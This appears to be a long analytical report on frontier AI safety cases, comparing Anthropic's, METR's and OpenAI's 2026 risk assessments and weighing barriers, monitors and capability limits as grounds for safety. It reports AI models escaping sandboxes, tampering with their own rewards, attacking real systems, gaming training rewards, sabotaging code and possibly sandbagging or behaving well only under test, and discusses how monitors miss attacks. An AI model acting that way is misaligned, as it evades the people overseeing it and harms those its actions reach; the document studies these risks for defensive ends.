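Anthropic's August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, with a cut-off date of 15 July. It lists eight pathways, including two that were not in the April report, which concern harm inside other AI developers and inside governments. Both had appeared in the Opus 4.6 report, but Anthropic left external use out of the April report because so few outsiders had the model.

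The new report is more formal. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outline of it on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic divides misalignment into types and breaks the expected harm from each into factors:

expected harm = P(this type occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of harm left unmitigated

| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
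|---|---|---|---|
| Known, from observed cases | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in certain contexts | Low in combination with harm | Low in combination with likelihood | Low |

The main support for the argument differs between rows. For known misalignment, Anthropic relies on the misbehaviour being minor and on catching it. It argues that a model would make several attempts, that many of these would be monitored, that the monitors would flag at least one, and that staff would then act. This is an argument from detection, although its first step is about the model's behaviour. For severe misalignment across many situations, the argument depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely. Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm.

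thezvi rejects even this modest claim. If a model were badly misaligned in most situations and nobody had noticed, then the company's picture of the model would already be so wrong that its safeguards would probably have missed the attack too. This is a good objection to counting detection as a separate layer in the second row. It has less force against a hard barrier, which works whatever the company believes about the model.

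The whole structure rests on the claim that models lack strong covert capabilities. In the formula for quiet weeks of public use, this amounts to claiming that *r* is high, so a dangerous model would have revealed itself by now. The LessWrong outline describes the resulting arguments as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. That reasoning is legitimate when *r* is high, but a single mistake about *r* would weaken the case for all three types.

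Anthropic also raised its overall rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, and kept it there in September. An earlier "low", in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, was a mistake that Anthropic corrected in June to match the "very low" in the body. Axios reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the increase. According to thezvi, the individual claims still add up to "very low", and Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less sure of the argument as a whole.

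In the August report, Anthropic lowered its confidence in all the grounds for its assessment together and shifted little weight from one to another. This is reasonable after a surprise, but it makes the report harder to use because a reader can't see which ground got weaker. The incidents were evidence about particular things, such as how much activity the monitors examined and whether anyone had checked the sandboxes. The outline does mention one specific change. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic became less confident that severe misalignment arises only in models that researchers deliberately train to have it.

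The grounds for assessing risk changed later that month. On 31 August, Anthropic described a new classifier for its internal cybersecurity evaluations, which looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while staff built a version of the classifier that would not reward the model for evading it.

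These changes make the argument depend more on barriers and on detection that acts before the harm. They don't restore the capability limitation, and no outside body has yet published a review of the revised argument. thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have asked for an external review of the August report and had not. METR's most recent published review of a broader Anthropic assessment covered the February 2026 risk report's section on automated research, which METR had chosen (METR, 2026). Anthropic says it plans to have METR examine the summer's incidents.

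### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the closest outside counterpart to the companies' own reports. METR asked the same question about all four developers, so their safeguards are easier to compare there than in the separate company reports, which cover different pathways.

METR did not find the agents' motives reassuring enough to dismiss the danger. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not keep it going under a serious investigation.

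The first half of that finding reflects barriers that were not enough to rule out the start. The second half again rests mainly on a capability limitation, the agents' limited ability to hide and defend what they had built. It also depends on detection, because a serious investigation begins only after somebody has noticed something. Detection can be slow, as in Anthropic's July experience, where evaluations had unintended internet access for about three months before anyone looked.

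The finding agrees with Anthropic's April ratings, which classed every safeguard against a rogue deployment as only a weak factor. The two assessments used different methods and found the same gap, but the organisations' views are not fully independent because METR had worked inside Anthropic.

### OpenAI's three safeguards

OpenAI has not published a comparable set of rated pathways. In August 2026 it named three safeguards that its development of more capable models relies on: monitoring, which detects concerning behaviour and allows a response; alignment, which makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely; and security measures, which limit what a model can reach. In this report's terms, these are detection, propensity and barriers.

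Capability limits are missing from the list. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to do damage. But OpenAI may still be relying on a capability limit it doesn't name. In a separate statement on Astra, it says that its monitors evaluate the model's chain of thought and trigger a security response to risky actions. Such monitors work best on a model that can't plan an attack without writing about it.

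Because OpenAI gives no ratings, an outsider can't tell whether it relies mainly on detection or on barriers. The pauses partly show what it thought was lacking. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then examined each workload before letting it resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave it time to harden and attack its research environments and to widen its monitoring. Astra workloads that didn't meet the new security requirements stayed stopped until staff had moved them, starting with safety and alignment research.

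OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it waited for better safeguards. It also wanted to study smaller runs first and gather more evidence of alignment, so the decision to go ahead depended partly on evidence about propensity.

A pause is unusually easy to assess in a control evaluation because a model that isn't running can't attempt anything, whatever its goals or abilities. The protection ends when the model starts again, and safety then depends on what the developer built during the pause.

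According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the Hugging Face incident had shown how urgent the new safeguards were, but that they were not a direct reaction to it. Fortune adds that OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development at the Critical threshold. So the pause shows that a promise made in advance had some effect, though it is hard to say how much the company would have stopped without the incident.

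### Should a developer count propensity?

Developers have reason to count propensity because harm requires an attempt. An assessment that treated every model as hostile would reach the same result for a well-behaved model as for a malicious one, so developers would get no credit for making their models better behaved. Propensity also matters most where safeguards are weakest. Monitors don't read everything, and after-the-fact review can't undo an irreversible act, but a model that isn't inclined to cause harm behaves well in those cases too.

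Anthropic also has evidence that a model's propensity to misbehave has causes it can find and change. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat. To test what this work might have prevented, Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

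This is better evidence than a clean alignment assessment alone, because it links a known cause to a change in behaviour. But it doesn't show that the cause is gone. Anthropic concedes that some flawed environments still get past review, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Critics doubt that developers would know if their models were misaligned. METR is concerned about evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only in the test. Anthropic treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as less dangerous than the pervasive kind, but thezvi points out that the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. He also asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice hidden misalignment when it had failed to notice its own models attacking real companies. He lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted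 agents with access to sensitive resources among the problems disclosed in the August report.

Evidence about propensity also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so its findings don't automatically extend even to similar later models. After a model update, the company has to assess the model's disposition again, whereas an unchanged firewall will still block the same connection.

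Risk assessments also draw on failures that have already occurred. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which frontier models acting as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Case studies can't establish how often a model would do such things in ordinary work, but they make it hard to claim that a model would never attempt harm. A safeguard has to handle the rare attempt as well as the typical session.

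The disagreement is partly about what "lack of propensity" means. Anthropic's evidence is strongest for the claim that its models have no hidden, long-term plan to cause harm, which even METR largely accepts. Its evidence that they respect limits while working on a difficult task is much weaker. thezvi complains that the August threat model concentrates on deliberate harm, whereas most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental to the agents' goals. This is too broad as a criticism of Anthropic's method, which in April counted the side effects of misaligned actions, though not honest mistakes or intentional misuse. But the complaint fits the events of the summer, when models broke into real systems to do well on a test.

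## How much confidence should a safety case place in each ground?

A safety case that sets propensity aside has to rest on barriers, detection and capability limits. These fail in different ways, which affects how long a claim about each stays true.

| | Hard barrier | Detection mechanism | Capability limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends it | A changed setting, or a model that can exploit a flaw | Lost coverage, a blind spot the model finds, or a slow response | A more able model, further training or better tools |
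| Gradual or sudden? | Sudden | Either | Gradual across models, but sudden for a company that upgrades |
| Would anyone notice? | Rarely, without regular tests | An outage, yes; a blind spot, no | Only by retesting |
| Does the claim survive a new model? | Evidence about settings does; evidence from attacks doesn't | Not without new tests | No |
| Does it transfer to another deployment? | No | Recall partly; coverage and response no | Mostly, with similar tools and number of tries |

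### How each ground comes to an end

A barrier usually fails suddenly, because a route is either open or closed to a given model. If an administrator opens a route by approving one more network destination, the agent keeps working and no alarm sounds, so people rarely notice unless they test the barrier regularly. After a model upgrade, a recent check of the settings still counts as evidence, but the old model's failed attacks don't. None of this evidence applies to other deployments, because it concerns one particular network.

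Detection recall may fall slowly as reviewers tire of false alarms, or drop to zero in a day if the monitoring software stops or the model learns of a blind spot. An outage leaves a gap in the logs that a second program can look for, but misbehaviour in a blind spot leaves the same logs as good behaviour. A new model may plan better and write less about its plans, so the company has to measure recall again. Another team that uses the same agent and monitor for similar work can partly rely on the recall figure, but not on the figures for coverage and response, which depend on each team's own software and staff.

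A developer's models tend to improve gradually, but a company that upgrades once a year gets a year's improvement all at once. An agent that has become able to steal files works exactly as before until it tries to steal them, so only a new test can reveal the ability beforehand. But capability limits transfer between deployments better than the other grounds do. A model that fails a demanding test by a wide margin will probably fail in any deployment that gives it similar tools and a similar number of tries.

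Bloomfield and Rushby give a general reason for caution about applying test results from one setting to another, which is that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings. They point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software separately. An AI model's tools are part of its surroundings, so a test of a model without a web browser is weak evidence about the same model with one.

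The more suddenly a ground can fail, the faster the developer has to react. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a developer that keeps attacking its own safeguards after release, forecasts the risk a month ahead, and acts before the forecast crosses a threshold. The forecast covers a month because the developer needs that long to fix a problem. This works well if the safeguards weaken gradually. If they could fail suddenly, the safety case must also show how much risk could build up in a month without working safeguards. That risk may be tolerable in the paper's example, where a malicious novice spends more than two weeks on each attempt. But a coding agent can copy a folder in minutes, so the developer has to respond much faster when the agent's safeguards fail.

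### A claim with conditions and an expiry date

A result such as "no harm in 300 trials" supports a success rate below about 1 per cent, by the rule of three, but it leaves out why the attempts failed and what would change the result. For the software company's coding agent, a more useful claim might read like this, with invented numbers:

> All 300 test attempts by version 4 of the agent to copy files out over the network failed, which gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of such attempts would succeed. Detection is the main ground for this claim. In further tests of 300 attempts each, 120 succeeded without the monitor, 6 without the network filter, and 9 when a much stronger model replaced the agent. The claim holds while the monitor checks every network action before it runs, every alert stops the agent, and the agent can't see the monitor's verdicts. It does not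 cover attempts to persuade an employee to send the files. It expires on 1 March 2027, and must be reassessed immediately if there is a new model, a new tool, a change of permissions or any loss of monitor coverage.

Identifying the main ground shows the company what to protect most carefully. Here, an hour without the monitor is far more dangerous than an hour without the filter. If the stronger model had succeeded 120 times instead, the company's next upgrade would pose a greater risk.

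Each reopening event needs a different response. After a model upgrade, the company has to repeat almost everything except its check of the settings. A new tool can open a route that nobody had listed, so the red team has to plan its attacks again with that tool. If permissions change, the company has to run new barrier tests, and perhaps new monitor tests if the agent can now do kinds of harm that the old tests left out. If the monitor loses coverage, the agent should stop until coverage returns.

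An expiry date is also necessary because some changes go unnoticed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that a deployment can degrade without anyone noticing as interfaces, permission prompts and tool connections change around the model, and calls continuous re-evaluation a basic requirement.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Signing it is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, but developers that sign must update their risk report when they have good reason to think its justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, additional tools, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model.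 Developers must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. Six months is a long time for a claim about barriers or capability to go without review, given how quickly models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

A reopening event helps only if someone notices it. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time an organisation takes to recognise that something it believed about a system no longer holds. Auditors can change a tool's permissions or cut off a monitor's data, then measure how long someone takes to flag the affected claims. Anthropic took about three months to recognise that it was wrong to believe its cybersecurity tests had no internet access. A company that commits to reopening its safety case "at once" is committing to a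 short invalidation latency, and it should test that claim like any other.

After each update, the developer has to argue the safety case again. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for this, whose top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The evidence includes a controlled update process, safety indicators that stay within bounds set in advance, and no statistically significant decline from the previous version. The last item is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the developer plants 100 attacks for each version and the monitor's misses rise from 5 to 10, the change is not statistically significant, although the true miss rate may have doubled. Bounds set in advance are more useful, provided the developer compares them with the upper confidence limit on the miss rate and not just the measured rate.

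Conditions also make a safety case useful in an emergency. In AISI's example, someone publishes a new way around a model's safeguards, and an incident team consults the case to decide whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient. The team can do this quickly only if the case lists the safeguards it depends on.

### Harm that staff can't undo

Detection can be enough when staff can still restore what they had after discovering damage late. They have to find all the damage, have an intact earlier version, and finish restoring it before anyone relies on the damaged one. The company can meet these conditions for weaknesses planted in unreleased code but not for stolen files. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise use the loss of secret information as their example of harm that can't be recovered from.

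Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a civil nuclear reactor to show why a barrier is the better protection in such cases. To address the fear that the reactor might explode like a bomb, an engineer could calculate that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the fuel into an explosive arrangement, but it is much more convincing to show that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Likewise, a safety case is stronger if the agent has no password for the payroll database than if a monitor would probably catch it using one.

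Safety engineers in other industries follow the same order. Feakins explains that they try to eliminate a hazard first, and reduce its likelihood or severity only if they can't. Removing the agent's access to a file eliminates one way of stealing it, whereas a monitor only reduces the risk. A safety case should therefore rely on barriers against irreversible harms wherever the agent's work allows.

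This rule has limits. An untested barrier may be worse than a well-tested monitor, and some jobs need an open route. If the company can't close the route, it can check each action before it runs, limit how much one successful attack could take, or not give the agent the job. It can sometimes also make the harm reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. But reversibility may depend on a barrier too. PocketOS could have recovered from its agent's mistake if the backups had been out of the agent's reach.

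Dykstra argues that accountable people, not the agent, must decide in advance which actions are reversible. For example, a security agent might be allowed to disconnect a suspicious machine from the network temporarily, but need an operator's approval to change the access rules permanently.

### The assurance engineers' critique

Bloomfield and Rushby think the main hazards in writing a safety case are complacency and confirmation bias, since developers naturally look for evidence that their system is safe. They recommend writing doubts, which they call "defeaters", into the case. The developer must refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. For the coding agent, an obvious doubt is that the monitor may have a blind spot the agent could find. Red-teaming can resolve part of that doubt, and a named manager would have to accept the remaining risk.

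Their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ties confidence to the number and severity of the doubts a developer has dealt with. Severity should count for much more than number, since anyone can pad a list with trivial doubts. Who raises the doubts also matters. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend that challengers inside and outside the company try to break the argument. One doubt on their checklist, that the argument may be circular, is especially relevant to capability tests. A developer may cite a test as proof that a model can't do something when the test's design already assumed that it can't.

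Feakins complains, more basically, that AI safety cases focus too much on the moment of deployment. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A case started at the end of development can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision someone has already made. By this standard, developers should start the coding agent's case months before the 300 trials, by asking whether the agent needs access to confidential files at all.

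This criticism is right about barriers, which engineers design and can therefore make safe from the start. It is less convincing about capability limits. However carefully developers train a model, nobody specifies in advance everything it will be able to do, so they have to find out by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is a weakness, saying that tests such as red-teaming give very low confidence when nobody understands how the system works inside. They conclude that more of the safety should come from the architecture around the model, such as a simple, well-understood guard that checks what the model does.

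Experience with Mythos Preview supports the demand for evidence after deployment. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) note in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic held a new 24-hour alignment review before using the model widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in later, monitored use. They want developers to rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. An expiry date is a simple form of repeated authorisation, because the deployment loses its approval unless someone renews it.

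### Which attacker should the case assume?

A monitor's measured performance can depend heavily on who attacks it. Anthropic's monitor caught nearly all the attacks that models wrote but almost never caught the best strategy of METR's human tester. Safety researchers disagree about which of these results a safety case should use.

The argument for assuming the best attack that humans have devised is that nobody can reliably measure which attacks a model could devise. The model might deliberately underperform in the test, or later encounter the strategy in its training data or during deployment. Some future model will probably also be able to find a blind spot that one person found in three weeks, so a safety claim that holds against the human attack should stay valid for longer.

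But the human tester had weeks of practice and feedback, which the model doesn't get. If the safety case must assume an attack that always works, a good monitor counts for no more than a useless one, and the developer has no reason to improve it. Engineers of critical systems also limit what they plan for. They prepare a nuclear plant for the largest credible tsunami, not the largest imaginable one, and call that tsunami a design basis event. Similarly, the red team in Clymer and colleagues' misuse case has to be more competent on average than the novices it represents, but doesn't have to include the best attackers in the world.

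A safety case should report both results, because the gap between them shows how much the monitor depends on a capability limitation. The part of the claim that depends on this limitation should expire with the next model, like any other capability claim. For irreversible harm, the developer should plan for the human attack, since a single success is enough to cause the harm and the developer may learn too late that the model has found that attack.

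### Is inability the firmest ground or the least durable?

Inability is an attractive ground because it doesn't depend on any other safeguard working. A model that is far too weak to carry out an attack will fail even if the firewall is open, the monitor is off and no staff are watching. Its weakness also protects against attack routes that the red team never considered. When AISI first set out its plans for safety cases, it judged that arguments from capability tests were enough for existing models, because these lacked the abilities needed for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control.

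The opposing view is that an inability argument is no longer available just when it becomes important. In their misuse example, Clymer and colleagues rule one out from the start because the model can already help with the harm. An inability case may also need support from other grounds. Barrett and colleagues examine one for cyberattacks that includes a promise to detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The case needs this promise because a model can't be tested on attacks that haven't been invented yet, so this part of it depends on detection.

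The disagreement is mostly about whether to value how strong an argument is or how long it will last, and a developer can estimate how long it will last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires 32 hours of skilled work, the developer's current model can reliably do one-hour tasks, and the length of task it can do doubles every four months. The model is five doublings short, so the inability argument should last about 20 months. If better elicitation could already get the model to do four-hour tasks, it is only three doublings short, and the argument should last about 12 months. If progress is also twice as fast as expected, the argument should last only about six months.

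Buhl and colleagues suggest building such a margin into the case. Their sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding, plus some further training, and requires a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance. Inability can therefore be the strongest ground for a model with a wide margin, but the leading models of 2026 have little or no margin left on many dangerous tasks, so their developers should expect inability to be the first ground they lose.

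### Can confidence be a number?

Bloomfield and Rushby separate how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. A developer might claim that the risk is at most 0.1 per cent and be 95 per cent confident in the claim. The remaining 5 per cent can matter more than the claim itself. If the risk would be 15 per cent in the cases where the claim is wrong, the overall risk could be as high as

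0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 15 ≈ 0.85 per cent

Lowering the claimed risk to zero would cut the total only to 0.75 per cent, but raising the confidence to 99 per cent would cut it to about 0.25 per cent. So a developer can use even a rough figure for confidence to decide whether to improve its safeguards or its evidence.

The trouble is that nobody has a good way to produce the figure. Barrett and colleagues tried it on the seven-day promise. They split the promise into seven parts and found that, to be 95 per cent confident in the whole, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part:

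0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

The seven-day promise is only a small part of a full safety case, so the whole case would need even more confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in judgements about future events. With lower example figures, multiplying the confidence in each part gave a total of 20 per cent. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part, gave zero.

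Multiplying the confidence in each part assumes that the parts are independent, which is risky when one team and one budget support all of them. Adding the parts' chances of failure is safer, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum. This holds whether or not the parts are independent, although Barrett and colleagues describe the method as assuming independence too. Oddly, both methods usually give a lower score to a more thorough case with more steps.

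Other work from the assurance field is also sceptical. *Safe AI* (2022) warns that more elaborate methods can give implausible results, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls calculating confidence a research topic and often uses a word such as "adequate" instead. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves would use such numbers mainly for less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues suggest using several AI models as a panel of experts to make the estimates more reproducible. That would make the numbers easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate, since similar models may share blind spots.

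The most trustworthy numbers in a safety case are those based on counts. The developer can count how often planted attacks get past its monitor, or how often a connection test fails, and state the uncertainty. A figure such as "90 per cent confident that the model is not sandbagging" is not based on a similar count. The developer can still use that figure to compare doubts and decide which to investigate first, but should not multiply it by measured rates and present the result as a measurement.
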